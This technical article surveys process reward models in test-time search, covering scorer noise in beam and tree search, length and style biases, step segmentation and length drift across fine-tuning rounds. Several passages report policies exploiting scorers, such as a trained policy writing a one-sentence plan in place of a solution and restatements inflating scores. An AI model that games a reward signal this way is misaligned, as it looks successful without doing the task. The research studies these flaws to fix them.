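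The quality of the scorer matters even without beam search. Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, but even best-of-N selection exploited it easily. They suspect that the labeled solutions, which GPT-4 had written, were too different from their own policy's solutions. For the PRM they eventually used, they recommend matching the search method to the problem. Choosing the best search settings for each difficulty level nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the responses, 16 instead of 64.

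### Why the winner tends to be overrated

Selecting the highest score favors overrated candidates even if the scorer has no systematic bias. Dalal and colleagues model each candidate's score as its true quality plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They assume that one of *n* candidates is correct and that its quality is Δ higher than that of the others, which are all equally wrong.

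The correct candidate's error is zero on average. But the search compares it with the luckiest of *n* − 1 wrong candidates, and the highest of that many errors is approximately

σ × √(2 log(*n* − 1)).

When this bonus exceeds Δ, the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the correct one. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the largest useful pool:

*n* = 1 + e^(Δ² ÷ 2σ²)

In their version of beam search, a beam of width *k* produces *k*² candidates per round, so the largest useful width is the square root of the largest useful number of candidates, rounded down. That width is 1 when the quality gap equals the scorer's noise, σ, 2 when the gap is 2σ, and 9 when it is 3σ. Reducing the scorer's noise therefore helps far more than widening the beam.

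The formula is best treated as a warning level because it errs on the side of caution. For 15 wrong candidates, it gives a bonus of 2.33σ, while the true average is about 1.74σ. Real pools also tend to contain more than one correct candidate, and beam search keeps several candidates instead of one, as Dalal and colleagues point out.

More basically, the limit isn't the point where search becomes harmful. With a gap of 2σ, the limit is a pool of only 8, but in a pool of 16 the correct candidate would still have the highest score about 59% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. If the scorer's errors are purely random and it gives the correct candidate a higher score on average, selection can't do worse than chance. If accuracy falls below that of a single unselected response, the scorer must be systematically scoring some wrong steps too high, as seems to have happened on Snell's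 easy problems.

Dalal and colleagues tested beams of width 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. They compared the PRM from *Math-Shepherd* with *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is under the policy itself. Lower perplexity counts as better. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Scorer | Policy | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
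| Perplexity | Qwen | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Perplexity | Llama | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Perplexity | Mistral | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| PRM | Qwen | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| PRM | Llama | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| PRM | Mistral | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

With the PRM, every policy did best at the widest beam, so the experiment didn't reach the point where widening starts to hurt. A width of 4 already took about a week of computing per subject and run. With perplexity, widening the beam never improved results by more than 0.1 points and seems to have hurt two policies, though the standard error for Llama at width 4 is 3.4 points.

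The two scorers differ in the text they cover as well as in noise. Dalal and colleagues used only the latest score in each round. The PRM's latest score covers the newest step, while perplexity is based on an average over every token so far, including the prompt. The longer the text, the less a single new step can change this average. That may be one reason candidates often had nearly identical perplexity scores. In one subject, the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of selections, and in one case a wrong path beat the correct one by 0.009. Dalal and colleagues recommend checking for such narrow margins in a small trial before widening the beam.

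They also propose, but haven't tested, subtracting the estimated bonus from the winning score. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score in a pool wouldn't change their order, so this could help mainly when comparing winners from pools of different sizes.

Their analysis doesn't cover accumulated scores, where the bonus would build up over the rounds. Suppose the search always keeps the highest-scoring of four equally good next steps, and the scorer's error is 0.1. Each kept step is then overrated by about 0.10 on average. The sum is too high by about 1.0 for a ten-step response but only 0.2 for a two-step response, while the mean and the latest score are too high by about 0.10 at either length. A sum therefore favors long responses more strongly after a search than in best-of-N selection, and a product penalizes them less.

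### How tree search chooses a branch

Monte Carlo tree search keeps a value and a visit count for every partial response in the tree, so it can return to a candidate it passed over earlier, whereas beam search drops candidates permanently. It repeatedly selects a branch, expands it with new steps, evaluates them, and uses the result to update every earlier node on the path.

A common formula for the selection stage is

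value + *c* × √(log *N* ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the number of visits to the branch, *N* is the number of visits to its parent, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the visits add up.

Developers must choose how to combine the step scores along one path into a result, and how to combine the results of paths that share a node. Suppose a tree has a short branch and a long branch, and the search has visited each twice, completing a response each time. The short branch gave step scores of 0.80 and 0.90 on one visit and 0.80 and 0.70 on the other. The long branch gave 0.70, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95 on one visit, and 0.70, 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30 on the other. Both branches have the same bonus, so the search next visits the one with the higher value.

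| Result of a path | Combined by | Short branch | Long branch | Visited next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Mean | 1.60 | 3.70 | Long |
| Sum | Maximum | 1.70 | 4.40 | Long |
| Mean | Mean | 0.80 | 0.74 | Short |
| Mean | Maximum | 0.85 | 0.88 | Long |
| Product | Mean | 0.64 | 0.28 | Short |
| Product | Maximum | 0.72 | 0.51 | Short |
| Last step | Mean | 0.80 | 0.63 | Short |
| Last step | Maximum | 0.90 | 0.95 | Long |

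The search soon returns to the second-ranked branch if the values are close. With means throughout and *c* = 1, it returns to the long branch after one more visit to the short one. With sums, the gap between the branches is 2.10, which the bonus can't soon make up for. If the long branch's average stays at 3.70, the search won't visit the short branch again until the parent has had almost 9,000 visits, far beyond a budget of 50.

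Averaging over visits counts every failed attempt against a branch. This penalizes long branches, which offer more places to go wrong, even if they also contain an excellent response. Taking the maximum ignores the failures, but it again favors paths whose scores are too high by chance. If all paths are equally good, the best of 16 noisy scores is too high by about 1.77σ on average and the best of 4 by about 1.03σ, so a branch can look better only because the search has explored it more.

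*OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) collects reinforcement learning data by tree search. It backs up the maximum when the same actions always lead to the same result, and the mean when chance plays a part, because the best result might just have been lucky. On five simulated robot tasks without chance, the method improved on ordinary PPO by an average of 18.7% with maximum backup and 8.0% with mean backup. On 57 Atari games that randomly repeat the player's actions, the mean did better in 22 and the maximum in 18, with 17 ties.

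Writing text involves no such chance, since adding a given word to a given response always produces the same longer response. Lu and colleagues therefore use the maximum for language models, and they prove that further search never lowers the expected result if the values are exact, which learned values are not. In a test with a small Qwen model and up to 15 extra branches per tree, the accuracy of the selected response rose by 11.9 points when the search could check answers against the known ones, but by only 2.5 points when it relied on a learned value model. Much of this gap is unsurprising, because checking against known answers identifies every correct response the search finds. Still, the gap shows how little of the benefit may remain when a scorer replaces the check.

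### Weighting a step by its distance from the answer

Another approach is to build length into the value itself. In ReST-MCTS*, Zhang and colleagues define the value of a partial response so that it starts at 0 and reaches 1 only at a correct answer. Let vₖ be the value after step *k*, and mₖ the smallest number of further steps that the policy needs to reach the correct answer. Let rₖ be 0 if the step is correct and 1 if it is wrong, the reverse of the usual convention. The step's weighted reward and the new value are then

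wₖ = (1 − vₖ₋₁) ÷ (mₖ + 1) × (1 − 2rₖ)

vₖ = vₖ₋₁ + wₖ, or 0 if that is negative.

The formula divides the value still missing, 1 − vₖ₋₁, equally among the current step and those after it. A correct two-step solution therefore has values of 0.50 and 1.00, and a correct five-step solution has 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00. Both end at 1, so a finished response doesn't score higher for being longer. Unfinished responses score higher when they are closer to completion. After one step, the short solution has 0.50 and the long one has 0.20, which steers the search toward the short one first.

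A wrong step subtracts from a response's value what a correct step would have added if the distance to the answer hadn't changed. In the paper's example, a response has a value of 0.67 with one step to go, and the next step contains a calculation error. The response still needs one step, now to correct the error, so its value falls by 0.17 to 0.50.

Steps that are correct but useless still raise the value. Suppose a problem needs two steps and the policy restates the question instead. The remaining distance stays at 2, and the formula adds a third of the missing value, which gives 0.33. A second restatement raises the value to 0.56, more than the 0.50 given for completing half the work. After six restatements it is 0.91. The training data may reduce this effect, because Zhang and colleagues measure the distance within the search tree. If the tree contains no shorter route from the padded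 response, the distance includes the restatements still to come. The value after six restatements, with two useful steps left, is then 6/8, or 0.75, which is still high given that the response has made no progress.

The stopping rule makes high values in unfinished responses more important. ReST-MCTS* stops searching when it selects a partial response with a value of at least 0.9, and it accepts that response as the solution. With perfect values, a correct ten-step solution reaches 0.9 after nine steps and a twenty-step solution after 18, so the policy has to extract an answer from a solution that is one or two steps short. A fixed threshold is therefore stricter for short solutions than for long ones.

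Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict these values, because they can't be calculated directly during search, when the answer and the distance to it are unknown. On test data, the first version's predictions were within 0.1 of the target 69.3% of the time. The model scores each new partial response, and the policy extends the best one by up to two steps. The search then averages that response's original score with the highest score found along the way. During backup, each earlier node gets the average of its children's values, weighted by their visit counts. A high value doesn't reliably mark the end of a response, especially when the answer is wrong, so the search also uses the policy to check whether the response has reached an answer.

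On MATH problems, ReST-MCTS* reached an accuracy of 41.5%, compared with 37.0% for a majority vote and 34.5% for a search that used the same value model but ranked finished responses by the product of their step values. The product suits these values poorly because it favors short responses. A perfect two-step solution has step values of 0.50 and 1, which give a product of 0.50, while a perfect five-step solution has a product of only 0.038. A two-step response that goes wrong in its second step has values of 0.50 and 0.25, so its product of 0.125 would rank it above the correct five-step solution. Some of the advantage of ReST-MCTS* over the product-ranked search may therefore come from the rule for combining the values, although the two also search differently.

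### Dividing a gain by the remaining length

Lu and colleagues use a length correction for another decision, where in a completed path to branch off and try again. At each position, they estimate how much better a fresh continuation would do than the recorded one. When chance plays no part and the value estimates are exact, this gain is the expected result of a new continuation minus the result of the old one. They then divide it by a power of the number of steps from that position to the end:

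gain ÷ (remaining steps)^ξ

With ξ = 0, the search picks the position with the largest total gain, and with ξ = 1 it picks the one with the largest gain per remaining step. Suppose branching off with 100 steps left would yield a gain of 10, and branching off with 10 steps left would yield a gain of 3. The search picks the early position when ξ is 0, because 10 is more than 3, and the late one when ξ is 1, because 0.30 per step is more than 0.10. The choice switches at a ξ of about 0.52. Google's translation system applied the same kind of exponent to the length of its output, but here the exponent affects where new attempts begin. A higher exponent makes the search keep more of the existing path and vary mainly its ending.

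Lu and colleagues set the exponent ξ to 0.6 for the robot tasks and Atari games. They chose this setting because it gave the best combined result when they tested 11 exponents and eight branch limits on two of the robot tasks. The improvements over PPO come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the exponent contributed.

The language-model experiments use no length penalty because they measure the budget differently. In the robot tasks and games, the budget counts individual steps, so a longer continuation uses more of it. In the language experiments, the budget counts continuations, so one of 2,000 tokens uses as much of the budget as one of 20. Choosing positions by the uncorrected gain gave higher accuracy than choosing random positions or the midpoint on five of six mathematics benchmarks. A developer who pays by the token might still need the penalty, because longer continuations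 would use more of the budget, as they do in the robot tasks.

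## What step scorers favor and where steps are cut

A search may keep returning long responses because the rule that combines the step scores rewards extra steps, or because the scorer gives wordy steps higher scores. The responses look alike in both cases, but fixing one problem won't fix the other.

The two biases can also hide each other. Suppose four responses are equally sound and every step should score 0.90, but the scorer gives long steps 0.95.

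| Response | Product | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 short steps | 0.656 | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| 4 long steps | 0.815 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| 8 short steps | 0.430 | 0.90 | 7.20 |
| 8 long steps | 0.663 | 0.95 | 7.60 |

Multiplying step scores favors responses with fewer steps, and this scorer favors longer steps. Both biases favor a response with few, long steps, so four long steps beat eight short ones by 0.815 to 0.430. The biases nearly cancel when four short steps compete with eight long ones, at 0.656 to 0.663. A developer who saw only such near ties might conclude that the pipeline had no bias. Replacing the scorer with an unbiased one would then favor the short response (0.656 to 0.430), while replacing the product with the mean would favor the long one (0.90 to 0.95).

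To separate the scorer's bias from the rule's, one has to change either the scores or the rule and hold the other fixed. Zheng's tests in *StrictPRMBench* applied different rules to the same scores. The reverse test is to reword a step without changing its meaning and check whether its score changes.

### Longer steps with the same meaning

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) lengthened steps by repeating their text or by having the large language model DeepSeek rewrite them at greater length with the same meaning and logic. The same PRM consistently scored the longer versions higher than the originals. The published plots show the rewritten steps, which may also have been clearer, so part of the increase could be deserved.

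In their causal diagram, a step determines its own length and correctness. Correctness affects the PRM's score, as it should, but so does length. Other features, such as fluency and problem type, have a smaller effect. They don't treat every link between length and score as bias, because a step of one or two words can hardly express a correct argument.

They propose three corrections to a step's score *r*:

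- A *length penalty* subtracts a fixed amount for each token.
- A *bias estimator* is a second model that predicts how much of the score is due to length, and the correction subtracts its prediction. Its training makes the corrected scores uncorrelated with length among right steps and among wrong steps separately, while still distinguishing right from wrong.
- *Joint training* teaches the PRM to ignore length and the estimator to track it. The corrected score is (*r* − *c*) × *b*, where *b* is the estimator's output, squeezed to between 0 and 1, and *c* is a constant.

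The constant *c* can reverse the correction. Suppose *b* is larger for longer steps. With *c* = 1.1, a value that worked well for all three policies tested, *r* − *c* is always negative, so a larger *b* lowers the score. With *c* = 0.7, which worked best for one policy, a step with *r* = 0.9 has a positive score, and a larger *b* raises it.

To test the corrections, Zheng and colleagues pooled eight original responses to each problem with eight lengthened versions and ranked each response by its lowest step score. Lengthening a step didn't change the number of steps, so any preference for the longer versions had to come from the scores. The table gives averages over two mathematics benchmarks for responses by Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

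| Correction | Accuracy | Length of selected responses (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 440.2 |
| Length penalty | 58.2% | 397.6 |
| Bias estimator | 58.2% | 414.3 |
| Penalty and estimator | 60.1% | 314.5 |
| Estimator with joint training | 60.7% | 366.2 |
| All three | 61.5% | 257.9 |

The penalty alone changed little, while all three corrections together shortened the selected responses by 41%. For the other two policies, the full method shortened responses by 31% and 21% and raised accuracy by about one point. Half the responses in each pool were artificially long, so the reductions would probably be smaller in an ordinary pool. The accuracy gains are harder to attribute to the pool's design, because choosing an original over its own longer version doesn't change the answer.

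### One search budget, twice the tokens

A scorer's preferences can change how much text a search produces. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran searches with the same policy and budget but different scorers. Searches with the DeepSeek version of RLHFlow's PRM used nearly twice as many tokens as those with the Mistral version.

Both scorers started from the same Llama model and are named after the models that wrote their training solutions. The DeepSeek solutions averaged 333.1 tokens, with 58.4 per step, and the Mistral solutions averaged 236.9, with 46.6 per step. Liu and colleagues suspect that this difference taught the scorers to prefer different lengths. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining a scorer on solutions of another length, and the two sets of solutions may differ in quality too. The DeepSeek solutions were also only 1.4 times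 as long as the Mistral ones, though search could widen that gap by applying the scorer's preference again in every round.

The Mistral version of the scorer led to shorter responses, but this wasn't simply a gain in efficiency. In one example, it gave high scores to short responses with wrong answers, while the DeepSeek version led to the right answer but used more tokens.

Reward models that score whole responses also differ in which length they prefer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether such models choose a correct solution over an incorrect one on GSM8K. A Llama-based model from AllenAI chose correctly 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was the concise one and 56.2% when it was the verbose one. A DeBERTa model chose correctly 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. A fixed length penalty would therefore help some scorers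 and make others worse.

### Restatements, order and confident wording

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested whether PRMs favor particular structures and wording. They altered 4,687 solutions, many with planted errors, in ways meant to leave the answer and logic unchanged. They inserted restatements such as "Let me restate what we have so far", reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or opened each step with a phrase such as "Clearly" or "By definition". Five PRMs scored the steps, and each solution's score was the mean of its step scores. The table gives the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%.

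| Scorer | Restatements | Reordering | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The effect of restatements depends on both the scorer and the rule for combining step scores. Reordering changes neither the steps nor their number, so any effect comes from the scorer alone. But the reordering results are less reliable, because human reviewers rejected 11.3% of a sample of reordered solutions, compared with 3.6% for restatements. RLHFlow's scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness before any changes, so its low rates don't show that it is a good scorer.

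Restatements can make scores less reliable without raising them. With Math-Shepherd, they lowered the average score by 0.027 and reduced the correlation between score and correctness from 0.381 to 0.253. A restatement gives little evidence about whether the answer is right, so including many of them makes the mean less informative. Simple defenses caught few of the altered solutions. The best one, which also used a language model as a judge, flagged 19% of those with restatements and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones.

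Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found almost no preference for wordiness in two newer PRMs. Making the steps wordier changed a response's score by an average of −0.01 with a Qwen PRM and −0.03 with a Skywork PRM. This conflicts with *CoLD* only if all scorers share the same bias, and the *CoLD* accuracy tests used other PRMs, Math-Shepherd and one its researchers trained themselves.

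The Qwen result and the 47.6% in the table don't necessarily conflict, because the two experiments changed different things. Tiwari and colleagues added words within steps and took the minimum score, while Shihab and colleagues added steps and took the mean. A scorer can give high scores to steps that restate earlier ones even if step length doesn't affect its scores. Adding such steps can raise the mean but normally not the minimum.

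The newer PRMs were less reliable at judging logic. Deleting the question lowered the average score by only 0.07 with Qwen and 0.20 with Skywork. Inserting an invented assumption lowered it by 0.78 with Qwen but only 0.15 with Skywork.

Even if style doesn't affect a scorer's ratings of ordinary text, it may also start to matter once a policy has adapted to the scorer. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy with a smaller Skywork PRM as its only reward, which raised the average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording the trained policy's responses without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472, so the wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The Qwen PRM gave top scores to a single sentence announcing a plan, and a policy learned to write that instead of a solution.

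### Wrong steps that score well

Many PRMs are much better at recognizing correct steps than wrong ones. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that a Qwen PRM recognized 95.4% of correct steps but only 30.7% of wrong ones. They attribute this largely to the training data. In PRM800K, a set of human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of complete solutions are. A scorer trained on such data can do well by calling most steps correct. But some PRMs err in the other direction. GenPRM-7B recognized 73.9% of wrong steps but only 52.3% of correct ones.

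A scorer that approves almost everything makes padding safe, because an extra step will probably score well whatever its content. It also limits what search can achieve. Suppose a scorer simply passes or fails whole responses, and passes all the right ones and a fraction α of the wrong ones. If a fraction *p* of the policy's responses are right, the accuracy of best-of-N selection approaches

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × α)

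as N grows. With *p* = 0.30 and α = 0.69, the limit is 38%, however many responses the policy writes. Rejecting some right responses has no such lasting cost, since the search can sample more. The 0.69 is the Qwen PRM's error rate on single wrong steps, and a response with several wrong steps gives it more chances to notice one, so the real limit may well be higher.

Agrawal and colleagues retrained the scorer to rank a right step above a wrong one that continues the same partial solution, which reduced the share of wrong steps it approved from 69.3% to 47.1%. This training may also teach the scorer to penalize solutions that skip routine steps, and so to favor responses that write everything out. Of the roughly 220,000 training pairs, about 26,000 came from existing labels. Nearly all the others use a later step of the same solution as the "wrong" continuation, because it comes too early.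 For example, stating the roots of a quadratic equation before simplifying it would count as wrong even if the roots are correct.

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to remove a scorer's misleading preferences without retraining it. In one example, the scorer gave 0.973 to a step that requires *x* to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. The researchers attribute the fault to the training labels. In their causal diagram, features such as style, step length and stock phrases influence both how a solution is written and how annotators rate it, so the scorer learns to reward the features themselves.

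The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the PRM's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. It identifies features whose activity differs between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps. It then rescores each step with those features set to a range of typical values and averages the scores, weighting each by how common its value is, so that having the feature neither raises nor lowers a step's score.

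In beam search with three policies and two PRMs, the adjustment raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. It lowered the scores of wrong but high-scoring steps by only about 0.04 on average, so it probably helped mainly when competing steps had close scores. Adjusting random features had almost no effect, which supports Song and colleagues' choice of features. But they chose those features for their association with overrated steps, so the gain doesn't show how much of the overrating was due to length.

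### Where one step ends and the next begins

The number of scores a rule combines depends on how the pipeline cuts the text, and researchers have no agreed definition of a step. *TRACES* (2026) finds that cutting at blank lines is the most common method, while *PDCR* (2026) says that cutting at single line breaks and sentence endings is. Other pipelines train the policy to write labels such as "Step 1". *PACR* (2025) starts a new step at each line break or sentence ending, but merges fragments shorter than five tokens into the previous step.

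These choices can greatly change the number of steps. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) split 100 long reasoning texts into paragraphs and into sentences, and found an average of 111.7 paragraphs or 182.3 sentences per text. If every piece scored 0.99, the sum would be about 111 with paragraphs and 180 with sentences, and the product would be about 0.33 with paragraphs and 0.16 with sentences, even though the text is the same.

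Blank lines often separate text that belongs together. In an example from *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a small Qwen model puts blank lines around its equations, so "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" becomes a step with nothing in it to judge. Cutting at blank lines splits the simplification of one term into five steps, while cutting by purpose keeps it as one.

Xiong and colleagues had a language model divide solutions into steps that each serve a single purpose, such as setting up an equation or checking an answer. They then fine-tuned the policy to mark these steps as it writes, which gives fewer and more complete steps. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) replaces line breaks in existing solutions with spaces before a language model divides them again, so the original layout doesn't affect the number of steps. A policy that marks its own steps still determines how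 many there are, and training on the combined score could change where it puts the marks.

Other methods cut where the policy is uncertain about its next token. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) starts a new step when the policy's confidence drops, so a response with more of these drops has more steps than another of the same length. With positive scores, a sum would tend to favor the response with more steps, while a product would tend to penalize it. *Believe Your Model* (2026) found that cutting only at uncertain tokens made the steps too short, so it added a minimum step length.

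*PRPO* (2026) cuts each response at a fixed number of points where the policy is most uncertain, with a minimum distance between them. Every response that is long enough then has the same number of steps, so neither a sum nor a product of step scores can favor a response for its number of steps. However, the policy may become less uncertain during training, which makes the cuts less reliable.

Where a response is cut into steps can also determine how its score treats self-correction. *ATTNPO* (2026) starts a new segment wherever the policy expresses doubt, because such passages often contain redundant checks and separating them makes them easier to penalize. *Beyond the First Error* instead builds training data for scorers that can evaluate a solution after a mistake and through its correction. The same "Wait, let me check" could therefore lower a response's score in one pipeline and raise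 it in another. If a pipeline merges the check with the calculation before it, the two share one score, so the check can't change a mean separately.

In their survey of PRMs, Zheng and colleagues criticize fixed rules for dividing steps, such as line breaks, especially for code, where parts that depend on each other may be many lines apart. They suggest scoring small and large units together, or letting models learn where steps end. However, *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried sentences, line breaks and explicit tags with several ways of scoring the steps, and found no combination that gave a useful training signal for three model sizes on two datasets.

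### Scoring less often

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, kept the step boundaries at blank lines but varied how many steps a beam search adds between scorings. With a strong Qwen policy on MATH-500, peak accuracy was about 4 points higher when the PRM scored every third step than when it scored every step. Scoring every third step also reached about 88% with a quarter of the computation that scoring every step needed to reach 87.5%. A weaker Llama policy did best on the same problems when the PRM scored every step.

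The gain with the strong policy may come partly from larger, more meaningful steps, but scoring less often also frees computation for a wider beam. Chen and colleagues ranked responses by the last score alone, so the gain doesn't come from combining fewer scores.

They also found that a PRM's scores often barely change from one step to the next. In more than half of cases, the difference was less than 1% of the range of scores. When neighboring scores are that similar, each additional step adds almost the same amount to a sum, so the total depends mainly on how many steps the pipeline cut the response into.

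## Fine-tuning on responses chosen by search

If a search favors long responses, fine-tuning on the responses it selects can make the policy itself generate longer responses, and the next search then starts from that policy.

### From a search tree to training examples

A finished search leaves a tree of steps, and developers must extract training text from it. Suppose a search on the pencil problem produced the step "4 × 12 = 48" and then tried two continuations, one right and one wrong. The table shows what three common methods would extract from this tree.

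| Method | What goes into the dataset |
|---|---|
| Keep the best path | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 9 = 39, so she keeps 39. |
| Pair two branches | After "4 × 12 = 48", prefer "48 − 9 = 39" to "48 − 9 = 41". |
| Join two branches | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 9 = 41. Wait, that's wrong. 48 − 9 = 39, so she keeps 39. |

Pipelines that fine-tune on search paths differ in how many they keep. ReST-MCTS* keeps every path that reaches the right answer. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the two right-answer paths with the highest average step value for each problem. An easy problem may yield a dozen correct paths and a hard one only one. Keeping them all therefore tilts the dataset toward easy problems and whatever length their solutions have, and a limit of two per problem mostly prevents this.

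Paired branches share all their earlier steps, so preference training compares only the steps that follow. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to train models to reason about whether a request is harmful before answering. It pairs two continuations only if their values differ by more than a set threshold and the better one is also good enough by itself.

Length can still affect which branch counts as better. If a step's value includes the sum of all later step scores, the branch with more steps ahead of it tends to score higher, so a step like "Let me first restate the problem" may score higher than a direct calculation. If the value depends only on the final answer, as in STAIR, extra steps don't raise it by themselves.

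### Writing a detour into the data

Joining branches is different because the developers write the resulting structure into the data themselves, so no rule has to select it. Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* for ViGoRL, a model that answers questions about images and ties each reasoning step to a point in the picture. A larger model's tree search on 1,500 prompts yielded about 30,000 reasoning texts. Some go straight to the right answer, while others begin with a failed path, continue with a fixed phrase such as "Wait, this seems off. Let's try something else," and end with a path that succeeds.

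The researchers fine-tuned a small model on these texts and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers and valid formatting. On 300 spatial reasoning questions, the finished model backtracked an average of 0.47 times per response. The original model, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning alone, and a model with 72 billion parameters never backtracked.

The phrase in the data doesn't fully explain the change. Sarch and colleagues also trained a version on texts produced by search but without the image coordinates, and it backtracked only 0.02 times per response. They counted backtracks after reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear whether this version never picked up the habit or lost it later.

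The benefit to accuracy is also uncertain. On questions like those in training, fine-tuning on the search-made texts gave 62.9% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for fine-tuning on straight solutions from the same large model. On a different benchmark, the search-made texts gave 48.5% and the straight solutions 46.2%, each with a margin of error of 2.3 points.

A text that joins a failed attempt to a successful one is longer than the successful one alone. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the policy on all of it, so the policy learns to write the failed attempt as well as the recovery, unless developers exclude the failed part from the training loss. A later round of selection could remove this habit. If the PRM gives the wrong subtraction 0.20, the joined pencil text can't score above 0.20 under the minimum or the product, while the direct solution scores 0.90 under the minimum and 0.81 under the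 product. But under the sum, the failed step and the phrase both add to the score.

The survey by Wei and colleagues describes other projects that use the same idea. Agent-R builds examples of recovering from errors, and ASTRO teaches models to reflect and backtrack as a search algorithm would. The survey also describes Retro-Search, which edits in the opposite direction by going back over finished reasoning to look for shorter routes. Developers then train smaller models on the revised text.

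### How a small preference compounds

Suppose a policy's responses to a problem average 8 steps with a standard deviation of 2, and every step gets the same positive score. If the pipeline adds up the scores and chooses the highest-scoring of eight responses, it chooses the one with the most steps. For a normal distribution, the largest of eight draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen responses average 8 + 1.42 × 2, or about 10.8 steps. If fine-tuning on them raises the policy's average to 10.8 steps and leaves the standard deviation at 2, the responses chosen in the second round average about 13.7 steps.

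Multiplying step scores has the opposite effect. When all steps have the same score below 1, the product is highest for the shortest response. The selected responses average 5.2 steps in the first round and 2.3 in the second, which leaves little room to shorten them further.

The example is idealized in several ways, and the table shows how much some of the assumptions matter.

| Assumption | Winners, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
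|---|---|---|---|
| Spread stays at 2 steps | 10.8 | 13.7 | 16.5 |
| Spread grows in proportion to the average | 10.8 | 14.7 | 19.9 |
| Policy copies the winners' narrower spread | 10.8 | 12.7 | 14.1 |
| Summed score has a correlation of only 0.5 with length | 9.4 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Four of the eight responses pass an answer check | 10.1 | 12.1 | 14.2 |
| Half of each training set is original 8-step data | 10.8 | 12.3 | 13.0 |

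The spread after training matters most in later rounds. Winners resemble each other more than ordinary responses do, so a policy that reproduced them exactly would leave less variation to select from. Its second-round winners would be equivalent to the best of 64 original responses, and its third-round winners to the best of 512. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the policy's word choices more random, could restore some of the variation and with it the growth.

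Real step scores also vary, so the sum rarely depends on the number of steps alone. If the correlation between summed score and length is 0.5, length grows half as fast, which still adds more than four steps after three rounds.

The standard deviation has to be measured across responses to the same problem, because selection compares only those. Lengths across a whole dataset vary partly because some problems need more steps than others. If differences between problems account for half the variance, the standard deviation within a problem is 1.4, and the responses chosen in the first round average 10.0 steps.

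An answer check slows growth in response length by leaving fewer responses to choose from. With four responses left, the longest is only 1.03 standard deviations above the average length. This effect weakens as training succeeds, because a better policy produces more responses that pass the check, which gives the aggregation rule more to choose from. The check slows growth more if padded responses are wrong more often, but restating a true fact seldom changes the answer.

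Mixing old data into each training set limits how long responses become. If half of every set consists of the original 8-step responses, the policy's average length approaches 10.8 steps but never exceeds it. A hard length limit has little effect until responses grow close to it. A limit of 16 steps would rule out the winning response in only about 4% of second-round searches, but in about two thirds of third-round searches.

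Guan and colleagues start again from the original model each round because this worked better in their experiments than continuing to train the previous round's model. Restarting discards the old weights, but it offers limited protection against changes in length, because the training text still comes from the latest policy and carries those changes into the next model.

### What the training rounds measured

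None of these pipelines publishes the measurement that the calculation calls for, the average length of the selected responses in each round.

| Pipeline | How it picks training text | Rounds | What the published round-by-round results cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReST-MCTS* | All right-answer paths from a value-guided search | 2 | Accuracy |
| rStar-Math | Two right-answer paths with the highest mean step value | 4 | Accuracy, share of problems solved |
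| STAIR | Better and worse next steps, by average final reward | 3 | Safety and general ability |
| ViGoRL | Right paths, plus failed and right paths joined | 1 | Backtracks and other habits, counted once |

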